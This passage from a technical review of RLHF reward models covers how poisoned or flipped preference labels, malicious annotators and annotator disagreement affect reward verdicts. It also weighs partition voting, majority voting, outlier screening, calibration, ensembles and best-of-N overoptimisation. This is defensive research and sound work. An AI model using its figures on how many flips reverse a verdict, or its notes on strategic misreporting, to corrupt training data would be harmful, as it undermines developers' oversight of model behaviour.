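Running the models also takes a lot of computation. On a single graphics processor, the 500 models took 150 seconds to respond, while one model took 0.3 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay without reducing the computation.

#### How much the certificate covers

Ghitu and Wicker divided the HH-RLHF preference dataset into 20 parts and trained a model on each with DPO. Even when all 20 models agree, their verdict is guaranteed to withstand changes to only nine parts, and therefore any nine changed comparisons. RankPoison flipped 8,040 labels in the same dataset. To guarantee a verdict against that many arbitrary changes, a developer would need at least 16,081 models in complete agreement, each trained on about ten comparisons.

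Written answers are harder to protect than a choice between two options, because the models vote on each token (a word or piece of a word) and a change to one token can alter everything after it. With one comparison changed, the first token provably stayed the same for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine changed, it provably stayed the same for 10% to 46%. A refined voting rule with a run-off raised that range to 42% to 62%.

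Developers may care more about preventing a particular harmful answer than about keeping every word the same, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculated how many changed comparisons it would take to make the models vote for a given harmful continuation. These guarantees were stronger because an attacker has to gather enough votes for one specific token. With five changed comparisons, the harmful first token was provably impossible for at least 95% of prompts, but with nine the share fell to between 26% and 55%.

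The vote did much better against the PoisonBench attack than the certificates suggest. On OLMo-1B, it cut the Tesla attack's success rate from 49% to 6%, and it kept the rate below 6% for every model and subject. The certificates can't explain this, because changing 10% of all pairs almost certainly puts altered text in every part. Too few models probably learned the unwanted behaviour to win the vote, because each trained on only a twentieth of the altered pairs. Each also trained on only a twentieth of the honest pairs, so some of the protection may come from weaker training.

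An annotator's labels will usually be spread over many parts as well. If four malicious annotators each labelled thousands of pairs and the developer divided the pairs at random, their labels would reach all 50 parts and the certificate would offer no protection. A developer could instead put all of one annotator's labels in the same part. A vote of 40 to 10 would then withstand any 14 malicious annotators, however many labels each had changed. However, each model would learn the tastes of only a few people, which could make the vote closer even when no labels had been changed.

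Attackers may also adapt during training, for example by changing their feedback as a deployed model learns from its users. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) tests certificates for this case on a linear reward fitted to HelpSteer, an open dataset of ratings for helpfulness and other qualities. The reward was trained on scores for single answers, so the results don't directly give a number of flipped comparisons.

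### Safeguards during data collection

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each pair. They didn't test either safeguard, but a calculation shows that majority voting could reduce the influence of malicious annotators. Suppose four of 70 annotators are malicious and the developer assigns three at random to each pair. The malicious annotators would hold a majority on only 0.7% of pairs, compared with the 5.7% of labels they would control if each pair had one annotator.

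This calculation assumes that honest annotators agree. If 60% of them prefer A, three honest votes give A the majority about 65% of the time. Replacing one with a malicious vote for B lowers that to 36%. Majority voting therefore protects clear cases much better than contested ones. Collecting three votes per pair also means that a fixed budget covers a third as many pairs.

Stricter filtering can also let an attacker remove comparisons whose labels they can't reverse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues discarded a task when the three closest marks lay more than two points apart. If three people judge a pair and two honest ones mark it −1, a malicious mark of 3 can't reverse the label, but it does remove the pair from the dataset. With four or five annotators, the three closest marks can exclude the extreme one.

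Limiting how many pairs each annotator labels would also help. If 7,000 people had produced the 330,000 pairs in Wu and colleagues' example, each would have labelled about 47, and four malicious annotators would have controlled less than 0.06% of the data. But a limit per account would not stop someone who opens hundreds of accounts. A low limit also makes annotators harder to assess, because the voter filters described earlier compare each person's answers across many pairs.

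None of these measures helps if a contractor or publisher changes the labels after the vote. To detect the change, the developer would need the original individual judgments from a source the contractor or publisher couldn't edit.

Outlier screening looks for suspicious comparisons after collection. Wu and colleagues tested three defences against their language-model attack. One removed pairs with unusual features, another removed the pairs that an initial model fitted worst, and the third, ALIBI, added noise to the labels and then corrected for it. The attack flipped only 0.3% of the labels and remained almost completely successful against all three.

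ALIBI did better on Amazon reviews with 10% of the labels flipped. It cut the success rate of attacks promoting a bad item from 100% to about 60%, and of attacks demoting a good item to about 40%. On the simulated control tasks, it was usually the most effective defence, but the attacks often remained fairly successful.

Screening by poor fit can fail when the false labels agree with one another, because the model may learn them and then fit the honest labels badly. Yang, Xu and Lai tested a version of DPO that gives less weight to poorly fitted comparisons. Under their targeted attack, its divergence from the clean policy was 1.07, compared with 0.29 for ordinary DPO. The model probably fitted the attacked labels more easily, so the method gave less weight to the honest comparisons that contradicted them.

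*CURATRON* repairs a table of win probabilities and provably can recover the correct ranking despite arbitrary corruption. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the proof holds only if each of the n answers in the table has fewer than n/1,024 corrupted comparisons. The table would need more than 1,024 answers for the guarantee to cover even one corrupted comparison per answer, and most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt.

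## Annotators who disagree

Most labels that go against a majority probably come from honest annotators. But a dissenting label looks the same whether the annotator preferred the other answer, misread the question, or meant to corrupt the reward, so developers usually have to decide how to treat dissent without knowing its cause.

### How often annotators agree

People choosing the better of two pieces of work in recent studies typically agreed between 55% and 75% of the time. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, used experts from the relevant occupation, who took over an hour per comparison. The raters for *AttuneBench* (2026) judged chatbots' emotional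 intelligence.

| Task | Annotators | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | at least 3 experts per pair | two experts pick the same winner | 71.4% |
| Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | at least 3 experts per pair | all pick the same winner | 57.8% |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | occupational experts | two experts agree | 71% |
| Emotional conversations (*AttuneBench*) | 3 raters | two raters pick the same winner | 57.6% |
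| Use of remembered details (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 10 people, judging twice | one person picks the same side three days later | 68.0% |

Two people who chose between two answers by tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Lv and colleagues' experts had a kappa of 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 on arts questions to 0.50 on law. The three pairs of AttuneBench raters had kappas from −0.02 to 0.23.

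The retest in the last row, described earlier, suggests that people may agree with themselves no more often than experts agree with one another. People there repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. The tasks differ and the sample is small, but low agreement between two people doesn't prove that their tastes differ.

Published agreement figures also depend on whether researchers calculated them before or after cleaning the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers calculated it after removing outlying marks and strongly disputed pairs, as they had for HelpSteer2-Preference. This filter would make even random marks look more consistent. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose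 from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked the annotations. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed that dataset's individual annotations, including those for pairs its creators had excluded, and found a kappa of 0.389 for the preferences they implied. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 24% of these pairs and in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset.

### What a single label can't reveal

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a short answer, a long answer and one label, and the short answer wins 70 times. Perhaps everyone prefers short answers but annotators choose the wrong one by mistake 30% of the time. Perhaps 70% of people always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones. Or perhaps the prompts are ambiguous, and 70% of annotators read them in a way that favors the short answer. All three explanations predict the same labels, so a reward model trained on them would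 learn the same thing.

Asking annotators to repeat the same comparisons would help separate the causes of disagreement. If the cause is careless slips, the same person will repeat a choice only 58% of the time, whereas people with settled tastes will always repeat it. If the prompts are ambiguous, rewriting them should bring people into agreement.

Many datasets don't allow such checks. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that HH-RLHF and PRISM, two widely used datasets, have one annotator per prompt. Their dataset, Community Alignment, includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

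Even three labels per pair reveal little about how disagreement is spread. Agreement of 71.4% could mean that people split 83 to 17 on every pair, or that they are unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Three annotators would be unanimous on 57% of pairs in either case, but four would split two to two on 12% of pairs in the first case and 21% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading 50 pairs with diverging preferences from each of their two datasets. They allowed several causes per pair.

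| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors. They base this on evidence that the answers differed in ways people could reasonably disagree about. That evidence can't establish how many annotators were careless, because carelessness can't be detected from the answers.

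In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

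Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical answer. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. They also warn that repeating questions can't detect every problem. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will score consistently, but will be answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean "comforting".

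### Small margins and changes in hiring

Whatever its cause, disagreement among annotators shrinks the majority's margin, so fewer flips are needed to reverse the verdict. In 1,000 similar comparisons, reversing an 80% majority takes 301 flips, while reversing a 52% majority takes 21. The same applies to majority votes on a single pair. In Lv and colleagues' dataset, the experts were divided on about 42% of pairs. Where three experts split two to one, one changed vote would have flipped the final label.

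Hiring different annotators can change many labels in the same direction, even if every label is sincere. Suppose one group prefers longer answers 65% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. If the first group supplies 60% of 10,000 labels and the second supplies the rest, longer answers win 5,500 comparisons. Giving 2,000 of the first group's comparisons to the second group would, on average, erase that lead. Flipping 500 labels that favor longer answers would also erase it, but flipping 2,000 labels at random would not.

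In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of answers to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they presumably describe odds rather than points on the scale. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White or female participants scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on the study's measures than models trained on ratings from conservative, Black or male participants, respectively.

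Annotators at different companies may also rate the strength of a preference differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators often chose "better", while annotators at Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may train people differently, although the prompts differed too. If the loss gives strong preferences more weight, changing companies could change the reward even if annotators preferred the same response in every comparison.

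Differences between groups also appear in trained reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that these models consistently favor the opinions of some demographic groups over those of others.

### Why total wins decide the ranking

With three or more options, pooling comparisons from annotators who disagree can produce a verdict that most of them reject.

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to a question about treating a wound at home. A gives full instructions, B gives general advice and C refuses. Sixty annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40 are more cautious and rank them B, C, A. Each annotator labels all three pairs, which makes 300 comparisons.

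| Pair | Wins for the first answer | Wins for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 100 | 0 |

A has 120 total wins, B has 140 and C has 40. When items are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by total wins, so it puts B first. It also predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves in general that when "hidden context" affects the labels, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they received. An answer's Borda count is, up to a constant, the average probability that it beats another answer from the list. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of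 randomly chosen pairs and a reward that can give each answer any score. Real reward models learn from few comparisons per answer and share features between answers, so they follow the rule only approximately.

B wins even though A beats each of the other answers head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda voting. But 40 people rank A last, while nobody ranks B last. The better choice depends partly on how strongly people feel, which ordinary comparisons don't record.

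Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the learned reward favors answers that leave them out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants. Including the information helps on average if the other 20% gain 10 units each, but not if they gain only 2. The labels are 80 to 20 against it in both cases, so no method can recover the average benefit from these comparisons alone.

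B's lead is also easy to reverse:

- Flipping 11 of B's wins over A puts A ahead by 131 wins to 129.
- Replacing seven of the 40 cautious annotators with people who share the majority's ranking puts A ahead by 134 to 133. Each replacement changes two labels, both in A's favor.
- Removing C from the comparisons leaves A ahead by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.
- Comparing A with B more than twice as often as the other pairs also puts A first, if the percentages stay the same.

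Annotators can exploit this too. If 21 of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer the refusal to B, B falls to 119 wins and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Comparing their labels on A and B would not reveal the misreporting, because those labels are honest.

The choice of answers to compare matters as much as the choice of annotators, because even a perfectly representative group can't vote for an answer it never sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models by sampling four answers to each prompt. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

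### Methods for mixed annotators

#### Weighting people by reliability

A developer can estimate each annotator's reliability and weight their comparisons accordingly. In the wound example, the 40 cautious annotators agree with the majority on one pair out of three. If the developer weights people by their agreement with the majority, these 40 count for a third as much as the others, and A wins by 120 to about 87. This weighting treats the 40 as careless even though their disagreement is consistent.

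*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's preferences about robot behavior, avoids this by asking participants the same 20 questions twice and weighting each participant by how often their two answers match. Both groups in the wound example would keep their full weight if they answered consistently. But developers must pay for the repeated answers.

Even this weighting may not be neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings could arise simply because someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

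Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, let preference probabilities differ between raters. Their method, MASTER, picks the order that agrees with the most comparisons, much like the Kemeny median. It allows ties in the raters' scores and doesn't require developers to compare all pairs equally often. In the wound example, it ranks A first, because the order A, B, C agrees with 220 labels while B, A, C agrees with 200. Eleven flips between A and B would reverse this verdict too.

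The method's guarantee doesn't cover that example, because Zhang and Chen assume that every rater leans at least slightly toward the same overall order, and the 40 cautious annotators lean the other way. The guarantee allows for differences in how clearly raters see a shared order, but not for lasting disagreements about what is better. Finding the best order exactly is also computationally hard for long lists, so Zhang and Chen use an approximate search. The method only ranks a fixed list, so it can't score a new answer.

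#### Predicting a range of scores

Another approach is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues used several annotators' labels to train a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance. They tested whether it could distinguish pairs that strongly divided people from other pairs, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted the preferred answer about as accurately as the standard models. It still often fails to tell divisive pairs from the rest.

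*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts the probability of each rating on a scale, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. The model improved accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 2.9% to 7.4%. Those benchmarks mainly test whether a model picks the recorded winner, so they don't show that its predicted distributions match real disagreements.

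Developers still have to decide how to use the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Predicting a distribution of scores for each answer and ranking answers by the low end cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the low end gives the people who object most something close to a veto, which may be sensible for dangerous requests but seems less so for matters of taste.

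#### Separate rewards for groups

If groups want different things, a developer can train a separate reward for each. Wu, Xu and colleagues do this without knowing in advance which group each user belongs to. For each user, they subtract each item's losses from its wins. They then group users with similar results and fit a Bradley-Terry model to each group.

Learning a separate reward for each group can raise the flip count. In the wound example, reversing the order of A and B takes 31 flips in the larger group's reward and 41 in the smaller group's, compared with 11 in the pooled one. But this increase relies on everyone in a group agreeing. Within Ali and colleagues' demographic groups, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa, so splitting people by gender, politics or ethnicity would leave most of the disagreement.

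Learning a separate reward for each group requires more data. In Wu, Xu and colleagues' guarantee, the number of comparisons needed per group grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups roughly quadruples the total. A small group's reward is also easier for malicious annotators to corrupt, because it is learned from few labels. A developer who must set one policy for everyone, such as when to refuse, still has to choose between the groups.

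#### Reporting ties

Developers can also declare a tie when annotators are closely divided. This avoids presenting a 52% majority as a clear verdict, but it throws away information. If two answers get the same reward, RLHF leaves their relative odds as they were in the starting model, so any preference between them comes from that model rather than from the annotators.

Ali and colleagues found that training on all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. But the full dataset also had about three times as many examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from preserving annotators' disagreement.

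### Should a minority's labels count as noise?

The practical case for treating dissent as noise is that filtered datasets have produced good reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues' models scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks. When a question has a correct answer, majority voting can also remove mistakes. If each annotator is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Voting fails when most annotators make the same mistake, as in the earlier example of confident falsehoods.

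One objection to the filter is that it removes minority views along with mistakes. It is as likely to remove low-income students who want to hear about grants as people who weren't paying attention. Zhang and colleagues found that many disagreements concern length, format and taste, which suggests that this happens often. But Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that some apparent minority views disappear when the same person answers again.

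Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that how to treat disagreement depends on why the developer is asking annotators. If annotators stand in for the developer, the developer can overrule them and treat disagreement as noise. If they provide evidence about a fact, a majority vote may be reasonable, but if the question is what a community thinks, the division of opinion is the answer. Annotators may also have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system behaves. Coyne recommends separating these questions and collecting labels differently for each.

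Treating different kinds of disagreement differently fits the evidence better than a single rule for all labels. Outvoting someone who prefers "1+1=3" does no harm, because that person has made a mistake. Preferring the shorter account of photosynthesis isn't a mistake, and a reward model that learns only the majority's choice misses a real difference in what its users prefer. For questions such as when to refuse, Coyne's argument from authority requires a random or representative group of annotators. Replacing seven people out of 100 was enough to change the verdict in the wound example, so developers who rely on that authority need to protect recruitment as carefully as the labels.

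## How much confidence a reward model's verdict deserves

A large score gap isn't enough to justify confidence in a reward model's verdict. The gap doesn't show whether the model is calibrated, meaning that the preference rates it predicts match those observed among annotators. Nor does it show the sampling uncertainty, which is how much the gap would change if the developer collected new labels in the same way, or how many flipped comparisons would reverse the verdict. A verdict can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

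| Case | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| A developer multiplies every score by 3 | score gap: 1 becomes 3 | calibration: the model predicts 95% where 73% of annotators agree |
| A model predicts 70% support for its choice on 1,000 pairs; actual support is 75% on 900 pairs and 25% on 100 | calibration: support averages 70% | score gap: it favors the wrong answer on 100 pairs |
| A wins 502,000 of 1,000,000 comparisons with B | sampling uncertainty: A's lead is four standard errors | flip count: 2,001 flips, or 0.2%, reverse the verdict |
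| A wins 9 of 10 comparisons with B | flip count: half the labels must flip | sampling uncertainty: the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.1 to 4.3 |

Multiplying every score by 3 doesn't change which answer scores higher or how many flips would reverse the order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, since its purpose is to identify the better ones. The size of the gap between scores still matters in RLHF, because tripling the scores has the same effect on the policy as cutting the penalty strength β to a third.

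A verdict can also do well on every measure and still be wrong. If 8,000 of 10,000 annotators prefer a confidently stated falsehood, the reward gap is 1.4, the predicted 80% preference rate is accurate, the sampling error is small, and reversing the verdict takes 3,001 flips.

### Calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted outcome occurred. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

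Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives each prompt four answers and marks one as correct. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities of being the best answer. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in mathematics can make an answer entirely wrong, so a model's confidence is a less reliable sign that it has picked the right one.

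A benchmark with correct answers doesn't test whether a model predicts annotators' choices. Suppose 73% of annotators would prefer the correct answer in each of 100 pairs, and a reward model predicts 73% for each pair. Its predictions match the annotators perfectly, but it picks the correct answer all 100 times, so its calibration error on the benchmark would be 27 percentage points.

Published calibration errors vary widely. On the original RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports 26.7% for a baseline using Qwen-2.5-32B, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two of its own reward models. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error below 3% on another benchmark after converting each score gap into a confidence with the formula σ(a·gap + b). It chooses a and b on half the data and measures the error on the other half. This rescaling takes little compute, but it doesn't change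 which answer scores higher, so it can't correct a wrong verdict or make a fragile one harder to reverse.

### Confidence intervals

The width of a confidence interval for a Bradley-Terry score depends on the number of comparisons and on which items were compared with each other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the second factor as the connectivity and balance of the comparison graph.

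In the earlier example, A and B each met C 100 times, and the gap between A and B was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.29. The 95% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.77, so we can't tell which is better. If A had met C 190 times and B only 10 times, with the same win rates and the same total of 200 comparisons, the standard error would be 0.65.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals for a linear reward on fixed features. They also estimate how reliably different kinds of annotators choose the better answer, and the uncertainty in those estimates widens the intervals. They trained the reward on PRISM comparisons, with 2,048 features from a language model, and used it to compare two chatbots.

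For two film reviews, the gap in reward was 0.022 and the interval ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the comparison counted as a tie. For two replies to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the gap was 1.546, with an interval from 0.384 to 2.708. The winning reply used tequila instead of vodka, which makes a different drink. The interval shows only that the gap is unlikely to be sampling noise. Over 805 prompts, when a win counted only if the interval excluded zero, one chatbot had six more wins than losses.

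The formula for these intervals assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent because the answers came from different chatbots. But both scores use the same fitted weights, so their errors partly cancel when the answers have similar features. For example, two identical answers have a score gap of zero, yet the formula would still give that gap a wide interval. Liu and colleagues also provide a more conservative formula for answers that aren't independent, but its intervals are even wider.

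Like significance tests, neither kind of interval accounts for planted labels. If A wins 5,200 of 10,000 comparisons with B, the 95% interval for A's share of wins runs from 51% to 53%. If an attacker then flips 300 of A's wins, the interval runs from 48% to just under 50%. It is no wider than before, but it now indicates that B is better.

### Why an ensemble can be unanimous

A common way to estimate uncertainty in a neural reward model is to train an ensemble and measure how much its members' scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such methods. One trains 20 small networks on the same language model's representation of the text. Each answer gets an interval extending two standard deviations either side of its average score, and a verdict counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap.

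No method was best in every setting. The calibration error was usually below 10 percentage points, and starting from a language model already trained as a reward model often improved the results. Confident verdicts could still be wrong, and the researchers attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence. They didn't test flipped labels.

The 20 networks learn from the same labels and differ in their random starting weights. Their agreement therefore shows that the verdict depends little on those weights, but not that it has broad support in the data.

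In the earlier example, a correct arithmetic answer won 16 of 20 comparisons, and seven flips reversed which answer the reward scored higher. In an ensemble of 20 linear rewards trained to convergence on the original labels, every member would score correct arithmetic higher. If the ensemble were retrained after the seven flips, every member would score incorrect arithmetic higher.

Some developers train each member of an ensemble on a different random resample of the comparisons. This introduces sampling variation, but fewer than 1% of resamples would erase a lead of 16 comparisons to 4, so 20 members would probably still agree. In partition voting, by contrast, members don't share labels.

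How much the networks in an ensemble disagree also depends on the training settings. *RewardUQ* penalizes each small network for moving away from its own random starting point, which preserves differences between the networks. It also adds a term that pulls scores toward zero. Without that term, two networks could agree on the gap between any two responses' scores while one network's scores were all 5 higher, and the ensemble would look uncertain when it wasn't.

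### Answers unlike anything annotators compared

Reward models often score answers that differ greatly from those in the training data. For a linear reward, *RewardUQ* calculates the uncertainty of a score as

u = √(z'H^(-1)z),

where z is the answer's feature list and H is a version of the curvature matrix described earlier. The uncertainty grows when an answer has features that varied little among the compared pairs. This is a useful warning, but it assumes that the reward really is linear.

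Suppose annotators compared answers of 100 to 500 words, and the reward model's only feature is length. The fitted reward rises by 0.2 per extra 100 words, with a standard error of 0.02. A 500-word answer therefore outscores a 300-word answer by 0.4, with an interval from about 0.32 to 0.48. A 5,000-word answer outscores a 500-word answer by 9, with an interval from about 7.2 to 10.8.

The second interval is much wider, but both gaps are ten standard errors from zero. Both verdicts also have the same flip count, because reversing either one requires changing the sign of the same weight. Yet no annotator has seen a 5,000-word answer, and people may prefer longer answers only up to a point. If so, neither the number of standard errors nor the flip count would show it.

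The flip count can be infinite when no human evidence supports a verdict. If a feature never differed between the compared answers, their labels can't change its weight, which stays at its starting value unless a penalty moves it. No number of flips would then change a verdict that depends only on that feature. Ensembles are more useful than the flip count here, because members with different starting weights may disagree.

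### Why picking the highest score selects errors

Several experiments described earlier used best-of-N, a method that generates many answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This selects for good answers, but also for answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

Suppose each score is the answer's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 on average, and half of that is error. An interval around the score that contains the true value for 95% of randomly chosen answers would miss this answer's true value about 40% of the time.

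In this example, more samples still bring better answers on average, but a rare, badly overrated answer can change that. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true value of −3 but a score of 8.

| Answers sampled | Chance of picking an overrated answer | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −1.05 |

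The score keeps rising while the true value first rises and then falls. Aouad and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that found this pattern in language models. They also prove a limit on how much optimisation can achieve. In their theory, the average gain over the starting model can't exceed

s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of true rewards, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. K limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. For best-of-N, K is conventionally log N − (N−1)/N.

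With an illustrative p of 0.001, 300,000 comparisons support a K of about 6.4, which best-of-N reaches at roughly 1,600 samples. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that an error determines which one is chosen, and doesn't raise the limit. The theorem can't give an exact cutoff for real reward models because it assumes that the labels provide no information about answers nobody compared, whereas real models generalise from shared features.

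Liu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall. They used a separate reward model to grade the answers that their own reward picked, and the average grade rose from 253 for the best of 20 to 295 for the best of 40, then fell to 244 for the best of 128. They also tried picking answers by the low end of each score's interval. This gave higher grades in 17 of 20 tests, but the grade still fell from 300 for the best of 40 to 250 for the best of 128. They report no margins of error for these grades.

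Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured flip counts for the selected answers, and those counts could be unusually low. In the earlier example of 100 rare features, the policy could adopt the 19 that the reward scored wrongly. About 15 of those errors would come from three-to-two votes, which a single flip reverses.

### What a developer could report

Only a few verdicts justify a separate investigation, such as those that determine when a health assistant sends someone to a doctor. Suppose a linear reward with 100 features, trained on 10,000 comparisons, scores a referral to a doctor above advice on home treatment. A report on that verdict might look like this, with invented numbers.

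| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.6, which predicts that 65% of annotators prefer the referral |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Flip count | at most 55 of 10,000 labels (0.55%), confirmed by refitting |
| Largest share of influence held by one annotator | one third of the shift caused by those 55 flips |
| Fresh labels | 128 of 200 new annotators (64%) prefer the referral |

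The flip count comes from the same kind of influence search as the leaderboard audits, so it is an upper limit on the number of flips needed. The influence formula predicts that 52 flips suffice, but the verdict reverses in the exact refit only after 55. A neural reward would need the repeated retraining described earlier.

The fourth row comes from adding up the influence of each annotator's labels among the 55. One person accounts for a third of the total, so the developer should also remove all of that person's labels and refit the reward model. If the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the verdict doesn't depend on that person alone. If the gap disappears, the developer needs to find out how that person interpreted the task.

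The fresh labels provide the strongest evidence because they don't rely on the fitted reward. Their 64% majority is also close to the predicted 65%. Reversing that majority would take 29 flips, or 14.5% of the 200 labels, whereas flipping at most 0.55% of the training labels would reverse the fitted reward's verdict. Someone who had corrupted the training data would also have to corrupt the new sample.

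The new annotators should have enough time to check the facts, or they may repeat the original annotators' mistakes. If one of the answers came from best-of-N sampling, the developer should collect the new labels after the selection, since the original interval doesn't account for it. For a policy that applies to many prompts, such as when to recommend seeing a doctor, the 200 labels should cover a random sample of relevant pairs.

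### Are worst-case counts too pessimistic?

If nobody is attacking the data, the 55 most damaging labels are unlikely to be the ones that annotators get wrong. In the example above, if each label had a 10% chance of flipping at random, about 1,000 labels would flip. The gap would shrink only to about 0.48 on average, and the chance of a reversal would be less than 1 in 10,000. A developer who saw only the figure of 55 might discard a usable reward.

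A flip count isn't a probability, so the developer should also report the chance that random flips would reverse the verdict. For everyday verdicts, that chance may be enough. But a low chance of reversal under random flips doesn't show that the verdict would survive one-sided errors, which can arise without an attacker when annotators share a misleading instruction or a misconception.

The developer can therefore check whether the 55 labels have a common source. If no annotator, contractor or instruction accounts for more than 20 of them, a single ordinary failure is unlikely to flip enough of them to reverse the verdict. But if one contractor supplied 50 of them, one bad instruction to that contractor could nearly reverse it.
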